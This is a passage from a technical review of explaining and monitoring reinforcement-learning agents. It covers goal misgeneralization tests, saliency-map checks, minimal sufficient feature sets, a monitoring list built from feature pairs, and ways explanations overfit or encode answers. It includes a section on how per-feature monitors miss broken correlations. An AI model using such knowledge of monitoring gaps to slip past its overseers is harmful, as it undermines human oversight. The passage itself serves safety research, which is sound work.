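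The search can also fail because nobody knows the best possible return. One method uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as an estimate. In a harder maze with keys and chests, this estimate was poor because high returns rarely happened by chance in the levels that mattered. The most flexible search then did worse than ordinary training. ReCCoVER would have the same difficulty if none of its subset policies performed well.

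Another approach is to reward an agent for making the correlated features disagree. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, use this to correct a model of the environment, not to explain a policy. If the model links two features, they reward an agent for maximizing one and minimizing the other. They compare the problem to a rooster that crows before every sunrise. A person has to move out of earshot to discover that the sun rises anyway, and is unlikely to get that far by wandering at random.

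Some recent methods with similar aims don't separate correlated features. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb an agent's actions and learn which patterns of disturbance affect its return. This revealed biases and failures in a robot that plays table tennis. At the junction, however, disturbing the agent's actions would leave the light and the car ahead in agreement. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds 8 misleading features to the 4 real ones in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and turns the misleading ones into noise at test time. Its solution gives the agent only the 4 real features, so the agent can't use the others, but the designer has to know which ones are real.

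### Colour or shape

Decoupling tests can also show how much the result depends on chance. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

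The researchers noticed a flaw in the original test. Shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent, so they could repeat the experiment many times.

The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then chose between two objects in 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one needs about 96, so the researchers could use step counts to distinguish an agent with an unexpected preference from one that could not find its way. They also found that an agent heading for one object steps on an invisible second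 object first about 20% of the time, so a choice rate of 80% counts as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The same training had therefore produced some agents that seemed to follow shape and others that seemed to follow colour.

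Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store colour. A picture consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours either one. An agent that uses only the red channel detects no colour in a green line, so it goes to the gem.

With the backgrounds removed, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their preferences between these lines explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The color channel therefore explains much of the agents' behavior, but not all of it. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel and prefers the line is presumably responding to shape.

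Rare exceptions also arose by chance. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a single agent would almost certainly have missed this possibility.

The result of a decoupling test applies only to the agent tested, so a developer who retrains the agent has to test it again. This limit also weakens general statements about which features such agents prefer. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and they developed a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, and it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, they had only one agent per history, so they can't tell from their data how much the preferences depend on the random seed.

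### Testing what saliency maps suggest

Interventions can also test explanations that people have already given. Researchers often use saliency maps, such as the importance maps of the Pong agents, to argue that an agent has learned a particular strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims included an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

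They then tested three such explanations on two Atari games, using a version of the games that lets researchers change the position of every object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight the tunnel. If the agent recognises tunnels, the highlighting should move with the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

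In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent then earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the alteration. So the score did matter to the agent, as the maps suggested, although a player doesn't need it. But the highlighting stayed much the same in all four cases and was only weakly correlated with the drop in reward, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27.

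The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the highlighting hardly changed.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. This seems right, although its tests evaluate the maps more than the agents. The Breakout test measured whether the highlighting followed the tunnel, not whether the agent aimed the ball at it. An agent might aim at the tunnel wherever it is, even if the map doesn't highlight it.

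### Altered Atari games

Other researchers measure the agent's performance directly. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 Atari games, and the version that Blüml and colleagues used in 2025 has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Since the games' source code isn't public, HackAtari changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run. For example, it stops the enemy's paddle in Pong by restoring the paddle's previous position whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

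Blüml and colleagues made most of the games easier because difficulty alone could explain an agent's failure in a harder game. People improved on nearly all the variations they tried, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation there. Yet IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

Blüml and colleagues take such losses as evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where the alteration breaks one known correlation, but less so for the motorway game with the stopped cars. Agents that learned with moving cars may respond badly to a picture without movement, and the lower score doesn't identify a feature they used as a proxy. To show that an agent pursues the wrong goal, one has to demonstrate that it still acts competently and where it goes instead, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did.

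The human comparison has exceptions too. People did worse in Ms. Pac-Man when the maze was new, perhaps because they were tired or had memorised a safe route. Blüml and colleagues expect that developers may eventually train agents to handle these particular variations, which would make the tests less informative.

### Whether altered situations are realistic

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent's failure in an artificial situation may not matter. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of alteration, which helps show when the objection applies. A distortion changes the pixels without changing the game, for example by blurring part of the picture. Most saliency methods do this, and they may produce a picture that the game never could. A semantics-preserving alteration changes the game but keeps the relationship of interest, as when the whole scene is mirrored. A "fat-hand"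 alteration changes more than the tester intended. For example, if a tester removes all other traffic at the junction so that the car ahead can safely run the red light, the agent may also respond to the empty road.

One reply is to change the environment itself and let it produce the observation as usual, as the Atari experiments do. The image is then consistent with the state of the game, though ordinary play may never reach that state.

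In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a milder intervention, changing only the state in which an episode starts. Everything afterwards follows the environment's normal rules. They use these episodes to choose which features to hide from an agent that learns by imitating an expert, and prove that under certain assumptions their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. Testers can usually choose the starting state, even when they can't change a feature during an episode. But this helps little when the environment immediately restores the correlation, as in Pong, where the enemy's paddle follows the ball.

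Another safeguard is to test people or other agents in the altered situation. If they succeed, the situation is solvable and probably not absurd. ReCCoVER includes this comparison, but it also selects alterations because they are unfamiliar, and some of these may be impossible in practice. Someone who knows the task has to decide which ones are possible.

The objection has little force for the junction agent, because drivers do run red lights. The decoupling test shows that the agent will follow the car in every such case, and these cases make up 2.5% of observations in the road log. A developer needs both results, because the test alone doesn't measure how often drivers run red lights.

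## Choosing the few features to show and to monitor

An explanation or a warning display has room for only a few features. The simplest method is to pick the features with the highest scores, but this can leave out a feature that would change the agent's decision. A safer method is to look for a short list of features whose values determine the decision, whatever the values of the other features.

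### Sufficient sets and necessary features

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the agent's action the same, however the other features vary within a stated range. Formally, if the agent observes v and follows the policy π, a set E is sufficient when π(x) = π(v) for every observation x in the range that matches v on the features in E. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

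A feature is necessary if changing it alone, to some value within the range, changes the action. Every sufficient set includes all the necessary features, because a feature left out of the set is free to change, which could change the action.

At the junction, suppose the light (L) is green and the car ahead (C) moves, so all four policies with a perfect training return go. If the range includes all four combinations of light and car, the policies have these sets:

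| Policy | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|
| Reads L only | {L} | L |
| Reads C only | {C} | C |
| Goes only if the light is green and the car moves | {L, C} | L and C |
| Goes if the light is green or the car moves | {L} and {C} | None |

The sets distinguish the "and" policy from the "or" policy, although the two policies have identical Shapley values. But the sets depend on the range. If the range includes only the two combinations from training, the light and the car each determine the other. Every policy then has the same two minimal sets, {L} and {C}, so the light is sufficient even for the policy that never reads it.

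### Why the highest scores may not be enough

Suppose another agent goes when at least one of two traffic lights is green and no pedestrian is in the road. The two lights always match and are green half the time. The road is clear in 96% of observations, regardless of the lights. When both lights are green and the road is clear, Shapley values with overall draws give each light 0.24 and the pedestrian feature 0.03.

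The two highest-scoring features are the lights, but they aren't a sufficient set, because the agent would stop if a pedestrian stepped out. Either light would be sufficient together with the pedestrian feature, which is the only necessary feature of the three. The pedestrian feature scores low because the road is nearly always clear, so learning that it is clear now adds little.

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested how often the highest-scoring features from SHAP and LIME form a sufficient set for trained agents. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's responses near one input. For single decisions, SHAP's features formed a sufficient set in 2% of cases in a grid world and 23% in a robot navigation task. LIME's did so in 15% and 20%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method succeeded in more than 2.1% of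 cases. The test was strict, because each method could pick only as many features as the smallest sufficient set contains. A slightly longer list might have done much better.

Conversely, a feature can score high even though the decision doesn't need it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found cases where exact Shapley values ranked irrelevant features well above relevant ones. In an example from *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), an irrelevant feature had the largest score.

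A non-zero score for an irrelevant feature can be reasonable, although these papers regard such scores as misleading. For example, when an agent following the "or" policy is at a green light behind a standing car, the light alone determines its decision, so the car is irrelevant. If the light and the car are independent, the car's Shapley value is still −0.125, because someone who could see only the standing car would think the agent less likely to go. The score describes how the car affects a prediction made with incomplete information. It is misleading when used to decide which features the agent's decision depends on in this situation.

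Redundant features raise a similar problem. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X₁ determines X₂ up to some noise, X₂ determines X₃ in the same way, and X₃ determines the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. Their Shapley values are still 1/3 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃, so they get 39% of the credit.

### Finding a minimal set

A greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set by starting with every feature held at its observed value and releasing them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether any values of the released features could change the action. If they could, the algorithm returns the latest feature to its observed value and keeps it in the set. Otherwise, the feature stays released. One pass is enough because releasing more features can't rule out a change in action that was already possible, so a feature kept early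 is still needed at the end.

The verifier is a program that either proves that no input within given limits produces a given output or finds an input that does. Unlike a test on random samples, the proof covers every input within those limits. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature to be safe, so the final set may be larger than necessary.

For the agent with two traffic lights, the algorithm can release the first light because the second is still green. It then has to keep the second light and the pedestrian feature. If it had started with the second light, it would have kept the first instead. So the minimal set it finds depends on the order in which it tries the features.

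The order in which an algorithm releases features can also affect the size of the set. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes between minimal sets, where no feature can be removed, and sets with the fewest features possible. In a toy network from Bassan and colleagues' 2023 paper, the first two of three features form a minimal set, but the third is sufficient on its own. An algorithm that releases the third feature first will end up with the two-feature set.

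One way to find the smallest sufficient set is to start from contrastive sets, groups of features whose joint change can alter the action. Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from each contrastive set, because otherwise the whole group could change and alter the action. The agent with two lights has two minimal contrastive sets: the pedestrian feature alone, and both lights together. Its smallest sufficient sets therefore consist of the pedestrian feature and one of the two lights. Finding the smallest set is hard in the worst case, but existing solvers can often do it.

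Contrastive sets are also useful by themselves because they show what would have changed the decision. *STACHE* (2025) finds the smallest changes to a state that alter an agent's action, and the surrounding region of states where the action stays the same. It works in environments with discrete states and needs no access to the agent's network. In its experiments, competent agents had narrow regions for precise actions, such as picking something up, and broader ones for general navigation. A short list of features that is enough for driving along an empty road may therefore be too short when the agent has to stop.

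### Explaining several steps

Most agents act many times in a row, and each observation limits what the next one can be. When a robot turns on the spot, for example, its distance to the target stays the same and each obstacle reading moves to the neighbouring sensor. Bassan and colleagues use such transition rules to explain a whole run of steps. Their explanation lists some features from each observation, and it is sufficient if fixing the values of these features forces the agent to repeat every action.

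In the toy example, the feature that is sufficient on its own also keeps its value from one step to the next. Fixing its value at the first step therefore determines both actions, so the explanation doesn't have to include any features from the second step.

One way to find such sets is to copy the network once for every step and apply the greedy algorithm to the combined network. But the time for each check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues' incremental method instead finds a minimal set for the first step while holding everything that comes later fixed, then keeps that set and moves on to the second step. Because the earlier actions are already certain, each check needs only one copy of the network. In the grid world, this cut the average time from 304 seconds to about 1 second.

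A second method finds the smallest possible set by working backwards. It looks for contrastive sets at a single step, then checks whether the earlier steps allow the change. It discards any change that the transition rules make impossible. If a change also requires different feature values at an earlier step, the method adds those features to the contrastive set.

Bassan and colleagues tested both methods on 100 runs of GridWorld, where the agent has 8 features per step, and 100 runs of TurtleBot, where a robot has 9. The runs had between 6 and 14 steps, and the researchers also explained the first part of each run at every possible length. Size here means the total number of feature values over all the steps:

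| Method | GridWorld: average size and time | TurtleBot: average size and time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm on each step separately | 34 values, 1 s | 24 values, 1 s |
| Incremental | 18 values, 1 s | 6 values, 764 s |
| Smallest set, working backwards | 7 values, 39 s | 5 values, 267 s |

All three methods finished within the time limit of three hours per step in at least 96% of cases. Ignoring the transition rules made the sets up to five times as large. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the agent's 64 feature values were enough to determine its whole path. These were part of its location at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

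These networks were very small, with two layers of 8 or 32 neurons. The explanations also depend on transition rules that someone has to write. If a rule for the junction stated that the car ahead moves exactly when the light is green, the verifier would accept the light as a sufficient set for the agent that reads only the car. The proof would be correct under that rule, but its conclusion would be wrong if the car ahead ran a red light.

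### Faster verification

Larger networks need faster checks, so *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave similarly and checks the resulting smaller network. The smaller network outputs a range that always includes the original network's output, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

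A check can fail on the small network even when it would pass on the original, because merging neurons makes the output less precise. When a check fails, the algorithm runs the input that caused the failure through the original network. If the original network's decision changes too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

They tested this on three sets of images:

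| Images | Average time per image, original network | Average time per image, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 208 s | 122 s |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The time fell by 36% to 56%, but a single traffic sign still took almost three hours. With a time limit, the method also found smaller sets. For the digits, the average fell from 409 pixels to 204 after 100 seconds, which is still too many for a person to usefully read or monitor.

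Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that test sufficiency on samples, produced sets that were truly sufficient for at most 25% of the images. This figure may make the methods look worse than they are, because a set fails if even one unusual combination of pixel values changes the decision. A set that preserves the decision in nearly all realistic situations could still help a person understand it, but a safety guarantee has to cover the rare exceptions too.

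Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save time by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier showed to be impossible in an earlier check of a network. These combinations remain impossible in any later check with stricter limits, so the verifier can skip them. The method was 1.9 times as fast on checks that split a large range of inputs into smaller ones.

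Reusing conflicts helped very little for minimal sufficient sets. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features. The benefit was small because conflicts carry over only after a failed attempt to release features. After a successful attempt, the next check allows more freedom, so the old conflicts may no longer hold. After about the first 20 seconds, the method did reach smaller sets sooner, which matters to someone who has to stop early.

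Both teams tested explanations of image classifiers, so the gains could differ for trained agents. Describing a scene by a few objects instead of thousands of pixels would probably reduce the computation much more, because the greedy algorithm needs about one check per feature.

### Several minimal sets

A decision often has several minimal sufficient sets, and showing only one can hide a fault. At a green light behind a moving car, the greedy algorithm may report {L} for the "or" policy, and an auditor who saw only that set might conclude that the agent obeys the light. The other minimal set, {C}, shows that the agent would follow the car through a red light.

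Running the greedy algorithm in different orders can find all the minimal sets when there are only a handful of features. There are too many orders to try when there are many features, so Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to propose sets and use a verifier that checks only whether a proposed set is sufficient.

Rewarding the proposals is difficult. If the reward depends only on success, a needlessly large set gets the same reward as a minimal one, and the program spreads its choices over large sets. If the reward also penalises size, the program ends up proposing only the smallest set. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward based on each proposal separately can work in general, because a single "yes" does not show whether the set contains a smaller sufficient set or repeats one already found.

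The remedy is to judge a batch of proposals together. If a set is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains it. The method measures how many of these sufficient sets the batch covers, and rewards each proposal for the coverage that the batch would lose without it.

The agent with two traffic lights shows how this works. Imagine drawing a random set of features that includes each feature with probability 0.7, the value used in the experiments. The coverage is the probability that the random set contains at least one of the accepted proposals. Suppose the program proposes three sufficient sets:

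| Proposed set | Coverage of the batch without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First light and pedestrian | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| Second light and pedestrian | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| Both lights and pedestrian | 0.637 | 0 |

The whole batch covers 0.637. Removing either minimal set lowers this, while removing the large set doesn't change it. If the large set had been the only success, it would have earned 0.343, so the program can still learn from oversized sets early in training.

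Tsui and colleagues tested the new method on logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sets each. When rewarded only for success, standard methods found none of the minimal sets and typically proposed 12 of the 14 variables. With a size penalty, the standard method found 1.3 sets on average. Two methods designed to produce varied proposals found 4.3 with the best penalty. The new method found 12.1, and 76% of its successful proposals were minimal.

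They also searched for sets of internal components that preserve a language model's behaviour on exam questions, and found about nine alternative sets per subject. In one subject, these sets used 189 components in total, but only 7 appeared in all of them, so any one set would have represented the others poorly.

The experiments did not include an agent's observations. One of the method's main assumptions holds for them, since holding more features fixed can never make a verified sufficient set insufficient. The verifier may be the greater obstacle, because training required tens of thousands of calls to it per formula, and each call can be slow on a large network.

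### A rule for the monitoring list

A sufficient set explains one decision, while an operator needs a list that remains useful throughout the agent's work. The definitions above suggest a list with three parts:

1. The features the agent relies on, meaning those in any minimal sufficient set over the widest range of situations that could really occur.
2. The features that the intended objective requires, according to the required profile used for objective-based scores, even if the agent ignores them.
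3. The pairs of features whose agreement the agent depends on, with one feature from each of the first two parts.

To find the pairs, one compares which features are sufficient over the combinations seen in training with which are sufficient over all possible combinations. For the junction agent that reads only C, the light is sufficient over the combinations seen in training but not over all four, while the car is sufficient over both ranges. The light therefore settled the agent's decision only as long as it agreed with the car, so the operator should monitor whether they still agree.

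The list for this agent consists of the car, the light, and their agreement. A policy that uses only the light would need just the light on its list, since that is the feature the objective requires. The list for the "or" policy would again include both features and the pair. An operator who had seen only the minimal set {L} would have left out the car.

Because the rule uses sets from many decisions, those decisions have to include rare actions. A feature that matters only for emergency braking might appear in very few sets and still belong on the list. Removing features because they score low is also unsafe, as Engelhardt and colleagues found when they hid several at once.

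### Why the pairs matter

Monitoring each feature separately can miss the change that causes the agent to fail. The table compares the junction agent's training with the invented road log and with a situation where the light and the car are independent:

| | Training | Road log | Light and car independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light is green | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Car ahead moves | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
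| Light and car disagree | 0% | 7.5% | 50% |
| Agent decides correctly | 100% | 92.5% | 50% |

If the light and the car become independent, the light is still green half the time and the car still moves half the time. A monitor that checks these two rates will detect nothing unusual, although the agent is now wrong in half its decisions. Only the rate at which the light and the car disagree changes, from 0 to 50%.

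On the road, the share of observations with a moving car falls slightly, to 47.5%. With 200 observations, this difference could easily be chance. An operator would need about 1,600 observations for the difference to exceed two standard errors. The disagreements are much easier to detect, because training contained none. At a rate of 7.5%, there is about a 96% chance that 40 observations will include at least one disagreement.

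For features with continuous values, the operator can monitor a correlation or a typical difference instead. In Pong, the operator could check how closely the enemy's paddle follows the ball. Monitoring pairs of features won't reveal every broken relationship, however. If two switches control a lamp that is on exactly when their positions differ, the lamp's state has no correlation with either switch alone. If an agent relies on the lamp, the operator would need to monitor the lamp and both switches together.

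### List length, cost and false alarms

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and twenty features form 190 pairs. If the operator monitors all of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 85%. The operator can reduce this by monitoring only the pairs that link a relied-on feature to a required one. Three relied-on features and two required ones form at most six pairs, which lowers the daily chance of a false alarm to about 6%.

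None of the studies above measures how many items an operator can follow or how often such a list gives false alarms. The list does have to use readable features, because five to seven values for a whole run in GridWorld or TurtleBot would fit on a small display, but hundreds of pixels for one image would not.

Most of the computation happens before deployment, when a developer searches for the sufficient sets. Comparing the light with the car takes almost no computation once the agent is on the road. But the operator needs a reading of the light even though this agent never uses it, and getting that reading may require another sensor or a program that finds traffic lights in the camera image.

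An alarm for every disagreement would go off 15 times in the 200 observations of the road log. In 10 of these cases, the light is green and the car ahead stands still, so the agent waits when it should go. In the other 5, the agent enters at red, which is much more dangerous. The operator could count the mistaken waits and reserve the alarm for entries at red.

Errors in reading the light would also cause false alarms. If the program that reads it mistook one colour for the other 1% of the time, the 90 observations with a green light and a moving car would produce about 0.9 false alarms, compared with about 5 correct ones, so 15% of the alarms would be false. If drivers ran red lights only a tenth as often, about 65% would be false at the same error rate, so the readings have to be more reliable when the dangerous disagreement is rarer.

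Requiring two consecutive readings to agree would remove most of these errors, provided the errors are independent. But it would also delay the alarm by one step, and the junction agent needs only one step to enter at red. A developer could still use the delayed alarm to learn that the agent needs retraining. Preventing the agent from entering would require a separate program that blocks "go" as soon as the light appears red, which would also cause some unnecessary stops.

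## How explanations overfit large and detailed observations

The rule for choosing what to monitor relies on explanations of the agent, which may be wrong when observations are large. Given thousands of pixels, a method can usually find some that fit an agent's recorded decisions, whether or not the agent uses them. Such an explanation is overfitted, meaning that it fits the decisions it came from but fails on new ones by the same agent. An agent can also overfit its own observations, but that is a separate problem with a different remedy.

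### An agent that overfits its observations

Observational overfitting is when an agent relies on details of its observations that are unrelated to the task. It does well in training, then fails in an environment that works the same way but looks different.

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace such failures to two parts of an agent. The encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers, and the decision policy chooses an action from that list. The agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and its own, then splits in two:

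recognition regret = best possible return − best return possible with this encoder

decision regret = best return possible with this encoder − the agent's return

Suppose the junction agent's encoder passes on only C, whether the car ahead moves, and the agent now drives where the car and the light are independent. No decision policy can be right more than half the time using C alone, so the recognition regret is 0.5 and the decision regret is 0. If the encoder passes on both the light and the car but the decision policy uses only the car, the recognition regret is 0 and the decision regret is 0.5. Retraining the decision policy would fix only the second agent.

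The best possible return is rarely known, so Hüyük's team estimate it by training a new agent in the test environment. To separate the two parts, they also keep the original encoder and retrain only the decision policy there.

They tried this in a small maze where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. During training, the colour of the key and door revealed the door's location, but in the test both were always grey. The observation has only 147 numbers, so an agent doesn't need a large picture to overfit. They also used a version of Pong that always plays out identically from the same start, and added a bar that counts frames, along with decorative images beside the game. An agent can win this version by memorising which move to make at each frame count.

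To produce different kinds of overfitting, Hüyük and colleagues hid parts of the picture from some agents. All the agents had almost no regret in training. In the tests, on a scale where the highest possible regret is 1, they had:

| Agent | Change in the test | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, full picture | Colour | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, false doors hide the real one | Colour | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
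| Maze, colours hidden | Colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pong, frame counter only | Starting position | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |
| Pong, frame counter hidden | Decorations | 0.642 | 0.001 | 0.641 |
| Pong, game field only | Decorations | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

High recognition regret means that the encoder keeps too little information, for example only the frame counter. High decision regret means that the encoder keeps what the task requires but also irrelevant details, and the decision policy treats the same situation differently when those details change. For the maze agent with the full picture, the split between the two regrets is imprecise because both varied widely.

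Forcing the encoder to keep less information does not reliably fix overfitting. When the researchers shortened the encoder's output for that maze agent, the agent's decision regret fell, but it then relied on the colour of the key and its recognition regret rose. Its total regret did not improve.

A correct explanation of the Pong agent would name the counter if the counter was all the agent saw. That would be alarming, but the fault would be in the agent. The agent that saw only the game field has no such fault, but an explanation of it might name a pixel that happened to be bright whenever the paddle moved up. That explanation would be overfitted, and no measurement of the agent's return would reveal it.

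### Chance matches

Suppose an agent has two actions, up and down, and an auditor looks for a pixel that accounts for m of its decisions. Each pixel is bright or dark with equal probability, independently at each decision, and is unrelated to what the agent does. For a given pixel, the rule "up when bright, down when dark" fits all m decisions with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The auditor would also accept the reverse rule, which doubles the probability to 2¹⁻ᵐ, or 1 in 512 for ten decisions.

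Atari agents commonly receive pictures of 84 by 84 pixels. That makes 7,056 pixels, so about 14 of them match ten decisions by chance. Almost none match 20 decisions, but a method that can combine pixels has far more candidates. One such combination is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two pixels is bright. There are about 24.9 million pairs of pixels, and about 47 of them match all 20 decisions:

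| Candidates | Expected matches, 10 decisions | Expected matches, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 7,056 single pixels | 14 | 0.01 |
| 24.9 million pairs of pixels | 49,000 | 47 |
| 20 single features | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| 190 pairs of features | 0.4 | 0.0004 |

With 20 features instead of 7,056 pixels, a single feature is unlikely to match ten decisions by chance, and a pair is very unlikely to match 20.

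Dividing each pixel's brightness more finely also adds matches. Suppose the auditor can choose any brightness threshold, and the agent went up five times and down five times. An unrelated pixel separates the two actions if its five highest values all occur with the same action, which has a probability of 2 in 252. About 56 pixels would then match, four times as many as when each pixel is recorded only as bright or dark.

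Adding decisions removes chance matches quickly, because one more decision offsets a doubling of the number of candidates. To bring the expected number of chance matches below 0.01, the auditor needs 21 decisions for single pixels and 33 for pairs. These decisions must be independent, and consecutive ones rarely are, so a few dozen can be hard to collect even from an agent that makes thousands. If a car waits at a red light for ten frames, every pixel that stays the same fits all ten decisions. A rare action, such as emergency braking, may occur only three times in the whole record.

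Neighbouring pixels also tend to have the same brightness. This doesn't change the expected number of single-pixel matches, but it makes them occur in clumps. Fourteen matching pixels in one patch look much more like a real object than fourteen scattered dots, although both can arise by chance. (The calculation for pairs does require the two pixels to be independent of each other.)

Chance matches mainly affect methods that fit a record of decisions, such as rules, policy graphs and surrogates (simpler models that imitate the agent). If a method instead alters a pixel the agent doesn't use and reruns the agent, the action won't change, however well that pixel matches the record. But scores based on return can still be high by chance if they come from a few random episodes. If the scores of 7,056 useless features have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest will typically be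 about 3.8 standard errors above zero. With 20 features, it would be about 1.9.

### Masked observations unlike any in training

Withholding features from large observations creates its own problem, because an image with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the agent encountered in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) studies this problem in neural text classifiers.

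They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a network learned from its data. But when the masked input is unlike the training data, the network's response may depend largely on its random starting weights and other settings that the explanation was not meant to measure. For example, a network might be trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Masking the word replaces it with a blank marker that never occurred in training. The importance of every word then depends on how the network responds to the marker, and the training data did nothing to determine that response.

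Hase and colleagues trained two standard language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five removal methods. Even with the same words missing, accuracy could differ by more than ten percentage points between methods.

Their remedy is to add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This made the networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text and lowered their accuracy on complete text by only 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

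Training with masked copies also changed how good the explanations seemed. The researchers searched for sets of words, between 5% and 50% of the text, that would preserve a network's confidence in its answer. For ordinary networks that compare pairs of sentences, a random search found sets that raised average confidence by 1.5 points compared with the full text. After training with masked copies, the best sets the same search found lowered it by 15.4 points. The short explanations had seemed complete because unfamiliar input can easily push an ordinary network's confidence to an extreme. The change was much smaller on the other datasets.

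Auditors can still use unfamiliar inputs if the agent could encounter them, and the same condition applies to overall draws. The junction agent may well encounter a car that runs a red light, but it will never encounter a picture with 80% of its pixels blanked out. Adding masked observations to the training produces a different agent, so developers can use this remedy but auditors can't.

### Selectors that encode the answer

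Testing many sets of pixels for every decision is slow, so some methods train a network, the selector, to pick the important features of each observation in one pass. A second network, the predictor, predicts the decision from these features alone. If the prediction is correct, the chosen features seem to contain what matters.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that this reasoning fails when the two networks are trained together. They applied L2X, a popular method of this kind, to pictures of handwritten digits and let it select one pixel per picture. The predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, even though one pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits. This is possible because the selector identifies the digit from the whole picture and then picks a pixel whose position stands for that digit, and the predictor learns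 the code.

The optimal selector provably picks at most one feature when the observation fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and the method penalises long selections. Most image-based agents with a deterministic policy meet these conditions, since Atari games have at most 18 actions and the image has 7,056 pixels.

The result can be very misleading for the junction agent that reads only the car ahead. A selector could show the light whenever the agent goes and nothing whenever it waits. The predictor can then reproduce every decision by learning that "something shown" means "go". This explanation uses fewer features on average than a faithful one that always shows the car, but the agent would seem to the auditor to go because the light is green.

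These selectors also wrongly leave out features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, the prediction depends on images of the heart. Otherwise, it may depend on a chest X-ray. The selector never has to show the blood test, because its choice between the heart images and the X-ray already reveals the test result.

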